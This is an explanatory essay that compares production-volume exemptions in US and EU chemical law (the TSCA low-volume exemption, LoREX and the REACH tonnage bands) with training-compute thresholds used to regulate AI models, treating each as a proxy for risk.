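# Production-volume exemptions in chemical regulation and compute thresholds for AI models

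## Hazard, exposure and the purpose of a quantity threshold

Governments often use a quantity to decide how closely to examine a product. Under US and EU chemical law, companies that make a substance in low production volumes, measured in kilograms or tonnes a year, submit less safety data or get a shorter review. AI rules in the EU and several US states put extra duties on developers whose models used an unusually large amount of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed in training. Both kinds of rules use quantity thresholds, fixed numbers above which duties are heavier.

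Legislators based thresholds on kilograms of a chemical and on numbers of computing operations because they expected each quantity to carry some information about risk, even though neither is harmful in itself. Splitting risk into its parts makes it easier to see what that information is.

### Risk as hazard and exposure together

A hazard is anything that can cause harm. Risk is how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. *Hazard vs. Risk*, a page from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), gives the example of a shark, which is a hazard when it is in the sea and a risk to anyone who swims with it. A hazard becomes a risk through exposure, which is how much contact people or the environment have with the hazard and for how long. For chemicals, *Basic Information*, an archived page from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), lists three factors that determine risk: how much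 of the chemical is present in soil, water or air, how much contact a person or animal has with it, and how toxic it inherently is. Toxicity is the hazard, and the other two factors make up the exposure.

Household bleach is a good example because nearly everyone encounters its active ingredient, sodium hypochlorite, both in the bottle and in tap water. The UK government's guidance page *Sodium hypochlorite* gives a concentration of about 5% for an ordinary bottle and up to 50% for some industrial bleaches. Water companies add the same substance to public supplies to stop cholera and other waterborne diseases. The Government of Canada's *Guidelines for Canadian Drinking Water Quality* suggest up to 5 milligrams per litre of free chlorine (the disinfectant that remains in the water). A litre of household bleach holds roughly 50,000 milligrams of hypochlorite, about ten thousand times as much.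 At the US limit of 4 parts per million, chlorine in tap water poses no known health risk, according to *Ensuring Our Water Is Safe*, a page from AWWU, the water utility of Anchorage, Alaska. A mouthful of household bleach irritates the throat and stomach. A commercial solution of 10% or more can perforate the esophagus and kill, according to the US fact sheet *Calcium Hypochlorite Sodium Hypochlorite* (ATSDR, 2002).

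The substance, and therefore its hazard, is the same throughout, but the dose, the route into the body and the length of contact differ. A sealed bottle on a high shelf gives no exposure, and so poses no risk while it stays sealed. People sometimes write this as "risk equals hazard times exposure". Nobody can calculate this product for substances in general, but the shorthand correctly shows that risk is zero if either hazard or exposure is zero.

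The distinction between hazard and exposure also applies to AI models, though a little less neatly. A model's hazard lies mostly in its capabilities. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of a model that helps scientists develop medicines but could also help terrorists develop toxins. They call capability a key risk factor and an imperfect stand-in for risk, but add that risk also depends on much else, such as how many malicious actors there are, how able and willing they are to use the model, and how well society has prepared. The closest equivalent to exposure is how widely people use the model and how heavily they rely on it.

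### Why regulators count something else

To work out a risk, a regulator needs to know both the hazard and the exposure, and often it knows neither well. According to EPA's *About Risk Assessment*, information is usually limited on at least one of the points an assessment needs, so assessors estimate exposures, use judgment and lean toward assumptions that protect health. In its 2003 impact assessment for REACH (the regulation under which makers and importers now register chemicals and supply data on them), the European Commission wrote that the older law had not produced enough information about the properties of substances first marketed before 1981. The European Environmental Bureau, a campaign group, complained in EEB (2022) that proposals to restrict chemicals in the EU also generally lacked adequate information on use and exposure, a gap the EU's own scientific committees had repeatedly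 noted.

Regulators would like to require expensive tests only for risky substances, but they need the tests to find out which substances are risky. Demanding full data on everything would solve this problem, but it would be very expensive for makers of harmless products and would heavily burden the officials who must read the files. AI regulators are in much the same position. Koessler and colleagues judge that direct estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to base decisions on.

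An easier approach is to sort cases by a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for something hard to measure. A threshold is a proxy with a cut-off. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert working group wrote to inform the state's lawmakers, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which those who exceed a set value of some quantity receive more scrutiny.

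A useful proxy has to correlate with risk, because its other desirable properties are worthless without that correlation. The number of letters in a chemical's name, for example, is easy to count, available on the first day and hard to fake, but it would sort substances by risk no better than chance. The correlation can be imperfect, as long as cases above the threshold are, on the whole, more worth examining than cases below it.

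The quantity should also be easy to measure, and people should agree on how to measure it, or they will argue about who is covered. But quantities that are easy to measure tend to track risk less accurately. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) says that developers can measure training compute reliably but it may track risk poorly, while statistics on how people use a released model may track risk well but be hard to collect.

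Some duties make sense only if they apply early. The California report observes that it is difficult to expect a developer to follow rules about training data if it learns only after deployment that its model exceeds the threshold. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, since it has to budget for it. Test results are available after development, and effects on society can be seen only after release. A chemical company can likewise forecast how much of a substance it will make before anyone is exposed to it.

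The last property is that the number should be hard to falsify. Firms can cheat in two ways, and the first is to misreport it. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, think outsiders could catch this in AI, because the companies that rent out computing power can check how much a customer used without seeing the model. But existing regimes rely on figures that developers report themselves, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out. The California report cites an earlier AI policy in New York as a warning. Firms there decided for themselves whether the rules covered them, and hardly any visibly complied.

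The other way to cheat is to report truthfully but lower the number without reducing the danger. Heim and Koessler argue that this is hard to do with compute because, with a given architecture and training method, a developer who uses less compute gets a less capable model. A score on a particular benchmark would be easier to lower without changing much else. Heim and Koessler accept that better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability over time, but they class this as ordinary progress rather than cheating. That distinction makes sense for judging a developer's honesty, but it helps a regulator less, because a capable model falls below the threshold in either case.

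### The two errors

Most risks vary continuously, so any threshold will miss some dangerous cases below it and burden some harmless cases above it.

Suppose a regulator faces 1,000 substances, of which 50 are dangerous, and does not know which. If it sets a threshold that 200 substances exceed, including 35 of the dangerous ones, it misses 15 dangerous substances and burdens 165 harmless ones. If it lowers the threshold so that 400 substances exceed it, including 45 dangerous ones, it misses only 5 but burdens 355 harmless ones. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both at once, the regulator needs a better proxy or a second check by some other means.

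Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm each mistake does and who suffers it. A company that is regulated unnecessarily pays for tests and waits, but it knows this and can complain. When a regulator misses a dangerous substance, the people exposed to it bear the harm and may not know for years. Writers on AI worry about both errors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists sparing low-risk training runs needless delay as a main advantage of compute thresholds. The California report warns that thresholds based on company size can miss important models. DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, built a highly influential model that such a threshold could have missed.

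### Exemption, lighter review and trigger

The seriousness of an error also depends on what the threshold does to the cases above and below it. Three effects are common, and people easily confuse them because all three appear in a statute as a number.

A threshold can exempt small cases completely. For example, US businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue do not meet one of the coverage tests of the Fair Labor Standards Act, and the California report cites this as exempting them from the act's record-keeping duties. Nobody reviews these businesses under that rule, so any harm they cause can only be discovered in some other way.

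A threshold can instead give small cases a lighter review, in which the company files less or officials read the filing faster. The US low-volume exemption for new chemicals made at 10,000 kg a year or less works this way despite its name, since EPA still spends up to 30 days reviewing each application. The tonnage bands of REACH, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), also work this way, because the yearly volume determines which data a company must supply. A lighter review can still catch a dangerous case below the threshold, and the chance that it does depends on the quality of the review.

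A threshold can also trigger further scrutiny. US banks with $250 billion or more in assets come under closer supervision by the Federal Reserve, and online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks they pose to society. Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds to work as a similar "initial filter" that picks out models for notification, testing and risk assessment. Most of the safety measures would then depend on the results of those assessments. A false alarm does fairly little harm here, because the scrutiny can show that the model is harmless. A miss is as bad as before, because a dangerous model below the threshold gets no further scrutiny unless another rule requires it.

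Exempting small cases is logically equivalent to regulating only large ones, but the two approaches differ in their default. When the law starts from a general duty and exempts small cases, someone has to justify each relaxation, whereas when it starts from few duties and adds more for large cases, someone has to justify each addition. It also matters whether crossing the threshold settles what a company must do or only starts an inquiry. Heim and Koessler conclude from this that the cruder the proxy, the less costly and less final the requirements attached to it should be, a rule that applies well beyond AI.

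### Production volume

Production volume is the mass of a substance that a company makes or imports in a year. Regulators state it in kilograms or in tonnes of 1,000 kilograms. Because it is a yearly rate, a company that makes 9 tonnes a year for ten years has a volume of 9 tonnes, not 90. The argument for using it is that the less of a substance there is, the less there is for workers to handle, consumers to touch or rivers to carry away. Production volume does not measure toxicity, so it is the same for a company that makes a tonne of table salt a year as for one that makes a tonne of nerve agent.

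### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. Training means running large amounts of data through the model and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the stored numbers that determine its output. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. FLOP is a total, easily confused with FLOP per second, which is a speed. In an example from Heim and Koessler, one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated 312 trillion operations per second for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that rate, about 53,000 chips running for a week, or about a thousand running for a year, would reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The threshold that has become usual in the United States, 10^26 FLOP, is ten times higher.

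The argument for using compute as a proxy for risk depends on its link to capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute spent on training a model and its loss, a measure of its prediction error. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) attributes compute's use as a proxy to this predictability and to outsiders' ability to detect and count it. Heim and Koessler, who favor compute thresholds, still call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, because none of these three correlations is perfect. Others think that regulators should avoid it altogether, or use it only together with measures closer to risk. The count also stops when training ends, so a model that nobody uses can have the same training compute as one that hundreds of millions of people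 use daily. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the regimes it surveyed attaches a duty to inference, the computation spent on running a model for its users.

Production volume is said to stand for exposure, and training compute for capability, which lies on the hazard side. A regulator who relaxes the rules for a low-volume chemical is betting that few people will come into contact with it, however toxic it turns out to be, while one who relaxes them for a low-compute model is betting that it cannot do much harm, however many people use it. The contrast is less sharp if, as Heim and Koessler expect, more capable models attract more users, because compute would then be a rough indicator of exposure too. Whether the two thresholds serve the same purpose depends on how the laws apply them and on how well volume predicts exposure and compute predicts capability.

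## How the US low-volume exemption works

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the main US law on industrial chemicals, requires a company to send EPA a premanufacture notice (PMN) at least 90 days before it makes or imports a new chemical, meaning one that is not on the TSCA Inventory, EPA's list of chemicals already in US commerce. The act also lets EPA exempt a company from some or all of this procedure if EPA determines that the chemical "will not present an unreasonable risk". EPA used this power to create the low-volume exemption (LVE), which is open to companies that make or import 10,000 kg or less of a new chemical a year. A company that uses the exemption still has to apply, wait for a review and accept conditions.

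The rules are in section 723.50 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations, online as eCFR's *Chemical substances manufactured in quantities of 10,000 kilograms or less per year*. To see how they apply, suppose a company has invented an additive for industrial coatings and expects to make 2,000 kg of it a year.

### The notice and EPA's assumptions

The company files its notice at least 30 days before it plans to start production, using the same electronic form as for a PMN. The notice must give the additive's chemical identity, impurities, byproducts, physical properties, intended uses, and production sites. According to EPA's *Low Volume Exemption for New Chemical Review under TSCA*, the company must also submit any test data it has on the additive's health or environmental effects, and certify that it intends to start manufacturing within a year after the review ends. EPA spends two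 or three days checking that the notice is complete. If something is missing, the 30-day review does not begin until the company supplies it.

None of this requires the company to run new tests. A PMN doesn't either, so EPA does not start with a full set of toxicity studies in either case. EPA acknowledges in its *Exposure-Based Policy under Section 5 of TSCA* that test data on new chemicals are usually limited and that it often predicts their effects by comparing their molecular structure with that of chemicals it knows more about.

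EPA also has to estimate how much people and the environment will be exposed to the additive, and it makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The first is that the company will make the full 10,000 kg a year, even though it plans to make only 2,000 kg. The company can avoid this by writing the lower figure on the form and ticking a box that makes it binding. EPA then assesses the risk at 2,000 kg, but the company may not make more than that in a year until EPA has approved a new notice.

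The second assumption is about exposure. An applicant for an LVE may omit information on worker exposure and environmental releases that it does not know or cannot readily obtain. This probably happens often, since a company may know its own factory well but know very little about how its customers' workers handle the product. EPA generally uses bounding estimates instead, which are higher than the exposures of the most exposed people in the population. A company that can show its real exposures are lower therefore has a good reason to find out and report them.

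These assumptions make EPA unlikely to underestimate exposure, but they give less protection against a mistake about toxicity. If the additive is ten times as toxic as EPA predicted from its structure, a high exposure estimate may leave enough of a margin, but only by luck.

### What EPA must find

To approve the application, EPA must find that making, processing, distributing, using and disposing of the additive will not present an unreasonable risk, including to groups with unusually high exposure or sensitivity, such as workers, children or pregnant women. In the preamble to the rule that created the current exemption, EPA (1995) wrote that it would deny any application for which it could not affirmatively make this finding.

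The regulation also requires EPA to refuse the additive if it may cause serious acute effects, serious chronic effects or significant environmental effects under the expected conditions of manufacture, use and disposal. Effects on people are serious if they are likely to result in death, disfigurement or severe or prolonged incapacity. They are acute if they follow soon after a short exposure, and chronic if they take a long time to develop or follow from long exposure. Significant environmental effects include irreversible damage to valuable biological or agricultural resources, and any foreseeable loss of members of an endangered species.

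EPA applies the test to the additive, its impurities and byproducts, what the body turns it into, and what it becomes in soil, air or water. A coating additive would fail if it were harmless in the can but broke down into something that may do lasting damage to a fishery. PFAS, a large family of fluorinated chemicals, are ineligible for the exemption, as are some other persistent chemicals.

If the additive raises questions about toxicity or exposure that EPA can't settle in 30 days, EPA tells the company that the additive is ineligible. The company can then file a PMN or a new LVE notice that addresses the concerns.

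If EPA sees a risk that measures such as better ventilation or gloves would reduce enough, it can approve the exemption on condition that the company adds them to its notice. A company can also ask EPA to suspend the review while the company gathers information. Such suspensions were fairly common under the earlier version of the exemption. EPA reported that more than 12% of applications were suspended between June 1992 and January 1993 because the agency needed more information about exposures, releases or the controls on them.

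### How a full notice differs

If the company filed a PMN instead, EPA would have 90 days to review it and could extend this to 180. The main difference is what EPA can do at the end of the review. According to EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024), the agency must reach one of five determinations on each PMN and take the action the law requires for it. If EPA determines that the chemical is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk", the company can go ahead. If it determines that the chemical "may present" such a risk, it must issue an order under section 5(e) of the act. An order can restrict how the company makes and uses the chemical and require tests. EPA can later relax or lift the order if new information shows that the restrictions are unnecessary, or tighten it if they prove too weak.

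EPA's full review now normally ends in an order. National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that EPA made only 13 "not likely" findings in the first half of 2026, two of them for genetically modified microorganisms. Every other notice that completed the full review received a "may present" finding, which requires an order.

In an LVE review, by contrast, EPA cannot demand a study or impose an order, so if it is uncertain about the additive and the company has nothing more to offer, it can only refuse. The wording of the two standards reflects this. The LVE standard, "will not present an unreasonable risk", is on its face stricter than "not likely to present" one, and EPA must apply it in a third of the time. This makes more sense if safety depends partly on the volume cap, which EPA takes to limit exposure, and on the conditions the company accepts, rather than on the review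 alone.

### Conditions after approval

Once EPA approves the exemption, the company must keep to the sites, uses, and exposure and release controls it described in its notice. It must normally file a new notice before changing any of these. If it described the additive as a non-volatile liquid, it generally cannot switch to a fine powder that workers could inhale. It can move production to another site without a new notice only if each worker's exposure there is no higher and the site either releases none of the additive to surface water or keeps the concentration in that water at or below 1 part per billion (or another level that EPA has approved). It must then tell EPA within 30 days of starting production at the new site.

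The company must also tell its processors and industrial users which uses EPA has approved and which controls they need. If it learns that a customer is ignoring these conditions, it must stop supplying that customer at once, unless it has sent a written warning within 5 working days and received a written assurance within another 15. If the customer breaks the conditions again after giving that assurance, the company must stop supplying it and report the matter to EPA.

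If the company obtains test data or other information suggesting that the additive may not qualify for the exemption, even years after the review, it must send that information to EPA within 15 working days. This duty is useful but limited, because nobody has to look for such information. The company must also keep records of its yearly volume for five years and produce them when EPA asks.

If EPA comes to believe that the additive does not qualify, it can revoke the exemption. EPA first notifies the company by certified letter, and the company has 15 days to object or to explain how it tried to comply. A company that was already making the additive can continue until EPA's final decision if it replies in time. If EPA decides against the exemption, a company that did not act diligently and in good faith must stop within 7 days, and it cannot resume until it has filed a PMN and EPA has completed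 its review. A company that did act in good faith may continue if it files a PMN within 15 days, unless EPA issues an order against it. It can therefore keep selling the chemical for months after EPA has decided that the chemical does not qualify.

The conditions can also lapse for a reason unrelated to safety. EPA does not add exempt chemicals to the TSCA Inventory, so they remain legally new however long companies have been making them. If another company takes the same chemical through a full PMN and gets it listed, the chemical is no longer new. EPA confirmed in 2024 that existing exemptions for it then stop binding their holders, though other TSCA rules may apply instead. By February 2024, more than 460 exemptions, including some under a smaller scheme for chemicals with low exposure (described below), covered chemicals that had since reached the Inventory.

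### The end of approval by silence

Until January 2025, the company in the example could have started production on the thirty-first day if EPA had not replied. A chemical could therefore reach the market either because EPA had found no unreasonable risk or because EPA had not reviewed it in time. The second route was odd because the law calls for a determination by EPA.

Since 17 January 2025, a company may not begin manufacturing until EPA tells it that the chemical meets the terms of the exemption. EPA made the change partly to match the rules for PMNs, which have not been approved by default since Congress amended TSCA in 2016. When reviewers are overworked, the delay now keeps harmless chemicals off the market for longer, whereas under the old rule it could let a dangerous one through.

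Reviews have often run late. EPA (2025) said on 11 August 2025 that over the previous four years it had built up a backlog of LVE applications that it had not reviewed within 30 days. At the end of March 2025 it identified 79 awaiting review and assigned a dedicated team of risk assessors to them. By the end of May the team had assessed all 79 and made preliminary decisions on them, and EPA had assessed another 27. This was an average of 53 assessments a month, up from 15 previously. By the time of the announcement, about 80% of the 79 had received final decisions, and EPA was waiting for information from applicants on the rest. The number of applications more than 30 days old had fallen by more than 23%.

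EPA reported these figures about its own performance and left out some important ones. It did not give the total size of the backlog, so readers cannot convert the 23% into a number of chemicals. It also did not say how many of the applications it had granted. EPA attributed the gains to steps such as grouping similar cases, appointing expediters for each discipline and "just-in-time communication". These steps could speed up reviews without making them less careful, but readers cannot tell from the announcement whether they did.

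Despite the improvement, EPA was still missing its deadlines in June 2026, when National Law Review reported that the agency was taking longer than 30 days to review LVEs and longer than 90 to review PMNs. The backlog of all new-chemical submissions, including LVEs, was 571 on 1 June, only slightly below the 584 in January.

The rule has changed little since. Environmental groups and a trade union challenged the 2024 amendments in court, mainly over whether persistent chemicals should ever qualify for an exemption. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit rejected all their petitions on 26 August 2026 in a decision that does not bind later courts, according to National Law Review's *No Ban, No Problem*.

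Mondaq's *The Chemical Compound* (2026) describes a draft bill, released in February 2026 by the Republican majority on a Senate committee, that would write the LVE into statute with some modifications. The exemption currently exists only as an EPA regulation, which EPA can amend through rulemaking, as it did in 2024. The draft has not become law. National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reports that a temporary funding act passed in September extended EPA's authority to charge TSCA fees until 11 December and put off amending the rest of TSCA. In mid-November, Bergeson & Campbell's *Recent Federal Developments for November 2026* (2026), a law firm's monthly memorandum, still listed TSCA legislation as a possible topic for an industry meeting in December.

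### An exemption based on exposure

The regulation that contains the LVE also contains an exemption with no limit on volume. EPA created the low release and exposure exemption (LoREX) in 1995, for new chemicals that hardly reach people or the environment however much of them a company makes. The procedure is much the same. EPA has 30 days, it can refuse on the same grounds, and the company must keep to the uses and controls in its notice. To qualify, the company has to meet limits on exposure throughout the chemical's life, from manufacture to disposal:

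- **Consumers and the general public:** no skin contact, no inhalation apart from the small amount allowed from incinerators, and no more than 1 milligram a year through drinking water.
- **Workers:** no skin contact and no inhalation. Adequate protective equipment or engineering controls count as meeting this limit.
- **Surface water:** a concentration of no more than 1 part per billion, unless the company's data persuade EPA that a higher one is safe.
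- **Air, from incineration:** an annual average of no more than 1 microgram per cubic meter.
- **Land and groundwater:** no releases, unless the company shows that the chemical has a negligible potential to migrate into groundwater.

The surface water limit of one part per billion is about 1 microgram per liter, so a person who drank two liters a day of water at that limit would take in about 0.73 milligrams a year. For this reason, EPA normally presumes that a company that meets the surface water limit also meets the drinking water limit.

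For incineration, the company multiplies the kilograms released in a year after treatment (the daily release times the number of release days) by 9.68 × 10⁻⁶ to get a concentration in micrograms per cubic meter. An incinerator could therefore release about 103,000 kg a year before reaching the limit of 1 microgram per cubic meter, which is more than ten times what an LVE holder may produce in a year. EPA can set a lower limit in an individual case if it has concerns about serious effects.

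EPA's *Low Releases and Low Exposures (LoREX) Exemption for New Chemicals Review* calls production volume only an "indirect indicator" of exposures and releases, and says that an exemption based on exposure can generally gauge risk more directly. EPA nevertheless kept both exemptions. A company might prefer the LVE because it can leave gaps in its application for EPA to fill, whereas a LoREX applicant has to show what will happen to its chemical in other people's factories and waste. Many uses also can't qualify for a LoREX at any volume. If the company in the example wanted to sell its additive in household paint, it couldn't get a LoREX because people would get the additive on their skin, but it could still apply for an LVE.

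LoREX also has a limitation, in that it concentrates on exposure rather than toxicity. EPA warns that it generally won't be able to review test data thoroughly in the time allowed, and suggests a PMN instead if an assessment depends on a close review of a chemical's toxicity.

### Testing because many people are exposed

EPA also uses volume at the other end of the scale, to ask for more. Section 5(e) lets it regulate a new chemical while better data are developed, even if nothing suggests that the chemical is dangerous. It is enough that companies may produce it in substantial quantities and that it may also reach many people or enter the environment in large amounts. In 1988 EPA wrote internal guidelines on when to use this power. They apply to chemicals with a PMN and an expected volume of at least 100,000 kg a year, ten times the LVE limit, and set these criteria for exposure and release:

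| Who or what is exposed | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Workers, in total | More than 1,000 |
| Workers inhaling over 10 mg a day | More than 100 |
| Workers inhaling 1 to 10 mg a day on over 100 days a year | More than 100 |
| Workers with routine skin contact on over 100 days a year | More than 250 |
| Consumers | Presence in a consumer product where exposure is likely |
| General population, by dose | More than 0.003 mg per kg of body weight a day through drinking water, air or groundwater |
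| General population, by release | More than 10,000 kg a year released to the environment |
| Surface water | More than 1,000 kg a year after wastewater treatment |

EPA usually obtains the tests through an order it negotiates with the company. The results may show that a chemical is more dangerous than EPA predicted from its structure, or confirm that it is not. Either way, they help EPA judge how far to trust such predictions for later chemicals, including those it reviews in 30 days under an LVE.

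A company that makes no more than 10,000 kg a year cannot, over time, release more than that to the environment, so a single LVE holder could never exceed the general release criterion. But it could exceed some of the others. If most of the 2,000 kg that the company in the example plans to make each year washed into rivers, it would exceed the surface-water criterion of 1,000 kg, and a few kilograms a year would be enough to give 250 workers regular skin contact. The volume cap does not prevent either outcome, so EPA has to address them in its 30-day review or through the conditions it attaches.

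## How REACH ties data to tonnage

Under REACH, a company that makes or imports 1 tonne or more of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), and must submit more data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. The 10-tonne threshold is the same amount as the cap on the US low-volume exemption, 10,000 kg a year. Each company counts only its own tonnage. A company making 900 kg a year of a new chemical would need an application and a 30-day review in the US but no registration in the EU.

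Above 1 tonne, REACH is in some ways stricter than the US system. It covers both new substances and those already on the market, though ECHA's *Guidance on registration* (2021) lists exemptions that include medicines, waste, polymers (the long-chain molecules in plastics), and research on products and processes. Companies must also fill gaps in the data, with new tests if necessary, whereas EPA often predicts toxicity from a chemical's structure. But REACH does not require a safety review before sale. A company may start three weeks after it files unless ECHA objects, and at that stage ECHA checks only that the file is complete, without judging the quality of the data.

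### The four bands

In every band, a company must submit all the relevant information it already has about the substance's properties, and the band sets the minimum it must provide. REACH Online's *Article 12*, a copy of the provision that fixes these minimums, refers to four annexes. A company that reaches a new band must meet the requirements of the next annex as well as the earlier ones. The table lists typical tests and omits many smaller ones.

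| Volume per company per year | Annex | Typical tests added | Proposal to ECHA first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 tonnes | VII | Melting point, solubility in water and flammability; skin and eye irritation and skin allergy; mutations in bacteria; a single swallowed dose; short-term harm to water fleas and algae; how readily the substance biodegrades | No |
| 10 to 100 tonnes | VIII | Genetic damage in mammalian cells; a single dose through the skin or lungs; repeated doses for 28 days; a screening test for effects on reproduction; short-term harm to fish | No |
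| 100 to 1,000 tonnes | IX | Repeated doses for 90 days; harm to unborn young in one species; long-term harm to fish and water fleas; build-up in fish; breakdown in water, soil and sediment; short-term harm to soil organisms | Yes |
| 1,000 tonnes or more | X | Harm to unborn young in a second species; a larger study of fertility and offspring; long-term harm to soil and sediment organisms; in some cases, a cancer study | Yes |

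The Commission has revised the details several times, for instance in *Commission Regulation (EU) 2022/477* (2022), but the four steps have stayed the same.

In the two lower bands a company runs any missing tests and files the results, but in the two upper bands it files a proposal and a timetable and waits for ECHA's decision before testing. The upper-band studies are generally longer and more expensive, and several use many animals. If a proposal involves vertebrates, ECHA publishes it and gives outsiders 45 days to send in data that might make the test unnecessary. ECHA can then accept the proposal, change it, add tests or reject it. Under REACH Online's *Annex VI*, companies in any band may test on vertebrates only after exhausting other sources of data.

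Even at 1,000 tonnes, REACH doesn't automatically require a cancer study. According to REACH Online's *Annex X*, a company may propose one, or ECHA may require one, if two conditions hold. First, the substance must have a widespread dispersive use, or there must be evidence that people are exposed to it often or for a long time. Second, there must be a warning sign, such as abnormal tissue growth in an earlier study.

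### The chemical safety report

From 10 tonnes a year, a company must also write a chemical safety report, which sets out how dangerous the substance is and how people can use it safely. This is where REACH moves from collecting data on hazard to assessing risk.

The company first assesses the hazards to health and the environment, and checks whether the substance is persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT), meaning that it breaks down slowly, builds up in living things and is poisonous. If the substance is PBT or falls into a listed hazard class, the company must estimate exposure for each use, from manufacture to waste. It then compares each estimate with a level it considers safe. For human health this is the derived no-effect level (DNEL), which the company usually calculates from the highest dose that did no harm in an animal study.

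Suppose rats in the 28-day study showed no harm at 30 mg per kg of body weight a day. Leaving aside smaller corrections, ECHA's default method for workers divides this dose by 4 because rats and people differ in metabolic rate, by 2.5 for other differences between the species, by 5 for differences between workers, and by 6 because 28 days is much shorter than a working life. Together, these factors reduce the dose 300-fold, to a DNEL of 0.1 mg per kg a day. If painters who spray the product would absorb 0.2 mg per kg a day, their exposure is twice the DNEL. When exposure exceeds the DNEL, the company has not shown the use to be safe. It can refine its estimate, require better masks or ventilation, or advise against spraying. It must send customers the resulting instructions with the safety data sheet that accompanies hazardous chemicals.

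Companies don't have to do this calculation below 10 tonnes. A company in the lowest band gives only brief information about how people use the substance and come into contact with it, and it has no 28-day study to calculate from unless one already exists.

### From 8 to 120 tonnes

To see when the studies are due, suppose the company with the coating additive decides to make it in the EU as well. It expects to sell 8 tonnes in the first year, 15 in the third and 120 in the seventh.

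Because the additive is new, the company must register it and supply all the information required by Annex VII before reaching 1 tonne. The company then knows whether the additive irritates skin, causes mutations in bacteria or poisons water fleas, but not what happens to an animal that receives it every day for a month.

When sales pass 10 tonnes in the third year, the company must immediately tell ECHA which further information it needs. ECHA can put the company in touch with any earlier registrants who have the data, and the company may not repeat an existing vertebrate study. If no data exist, it commissions the missing Annex VIII tests, including the 28-day repeated-dose study, the reproduction screening test and the fish test, without needing ECHA's permission. Once it has the results, it updates its registration and adds a chemical safety report. It can generally keep selling in the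 meantime, so customers may be handling 15 tonnes a year before anyone has seen the results of a repeated-dose study.

At 100 tonnes the procedure changes, and the company sends ECHA proposals for the Annex IX tests it lacks, including the 90-day study and the study of unborn young. ECHA has 180 days to prepare a draft decision, EU member states can suggest changes to it, and the final decision sets a deadline for results. A 90-day study takes much longer than 90 days because the laboratory must also prepare it, examine the animals' tissues and write it up. The results could easily arrive two years or more after sales passed 100 tonnes. Until then, the company must record interim safety measures in its chemical safety report and recommend them to its customers.

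The new results may loosen or tighten those measures. If the 90-day study also shows no harm at 30 mg per kg, the company can divide by 2 instead of 6 to account for the study's length. The DNEL then rises to 0.3 mg and the painters' ratio falls to about 0.7. But if the longer study shows harm at 30 mg and none at 5, the DNEL falls to 0.05 mg and the ratio rises to 4. In that case, the painters would have been absorbing four times the safe level for years without the company breaking any rule on data.

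Minimum data requirements do not increase with sales between 100 and 1,000 tonnes, so they are the same for a company selling 120 tonnes as for one selling 900.

### Where hazard or exposure overrides tonnage

The lowest band has its own test of hazard, in Annex III. It matters only for older substances, broadly those on the EU market before REACH, because new ones always need the full Annex VII data. For an older substance at 1 to 10 tonnes, the company can normally supply just the physical and chemical data, such as melting point and flammability. It must add the tests on health and the environment in either of two cases:

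- **Severe hazard:** the evidence suggests that the substance is likely to belong in the top categories for causing cancer, mutations or harm to reproduction, or to be PBT or very persistent and very bioaccumulative.
- **Some hazard and wide use:** the substance has dispersive or diffuse uses, particularly in consumer products, and is likely to meet the criteria for any health or environmental hazard class.

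This directs tests to the substances that most need them, but the company has to identify those substances before testing them. It can predict toxicity from structure, as EPA does, though such predictions work less well for unusual structures. The arrangement dates from the negotiations over the law. Eerste Kamer's *REACH*, a negotiating paper on the Dutch Senate's website, proposed requiring full data for low-volume substances only where simple criteria raised a concern. Because fewer substances would need testing, it also proposed testing each more thoroughly, adding acute toxicity, biodegradation and harm to algae to the required data.

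Limited exposure can also reduce the data required. Annex XI lets a company omit a test that is technically impossible or scientifically unnecessary, for instance because good data on a closely related substance answer the question. It also has an exposure-based waiver that can remove the repeated-dose and reproductive tests that start at 10 tonnes, and any test in the two upper bands. To use the waiver, the company must show one of three things with a rigorous exposure assessment: that there is no significant exposure at any stage of the substance's life and any remaining exposure is well below a safe level; that everyone who handles the substance keeps it under strictly controlled conditions throughout; or, if the substance ends up inside a finished product, that it is never released from it.

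*Information requirements for the technical dossier for registration*, a guide from CNRS, the French national research centre, gives a simpler example of how exposure affects the data required. A long-term repeated-dose study may be unnecessary if only workers are exposed, under good controls and for a few days a month. This waiver resembles the US low release and exposure exemption, but it removes only particular tests, and the rest of the registration is still required.

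A company can't use the exposure waiver to avoid the basic tests in REACH Online's *Annex VII*. This makes sense because the waiver relies on the exposure assessment in a chemical safety report, which a company doesn't have to write if it makes or imports less than 10 tonnes of the substance a year.

Authorisation is one of two other REACH controls that apply whatever the tonnage. ECHA keeps a list of substances of very high concern, such as carcinogens and persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT) substances, and the Commission can decide that companies may use a listed substance only with its permission. After a set date, a company without permission can't use even a few kilograms, apart from some exempt uses. Volume still affects which substances are dealt with first, because ECHA normally prioritises those that are PBT, widely dispersed in use or made in high volumes.

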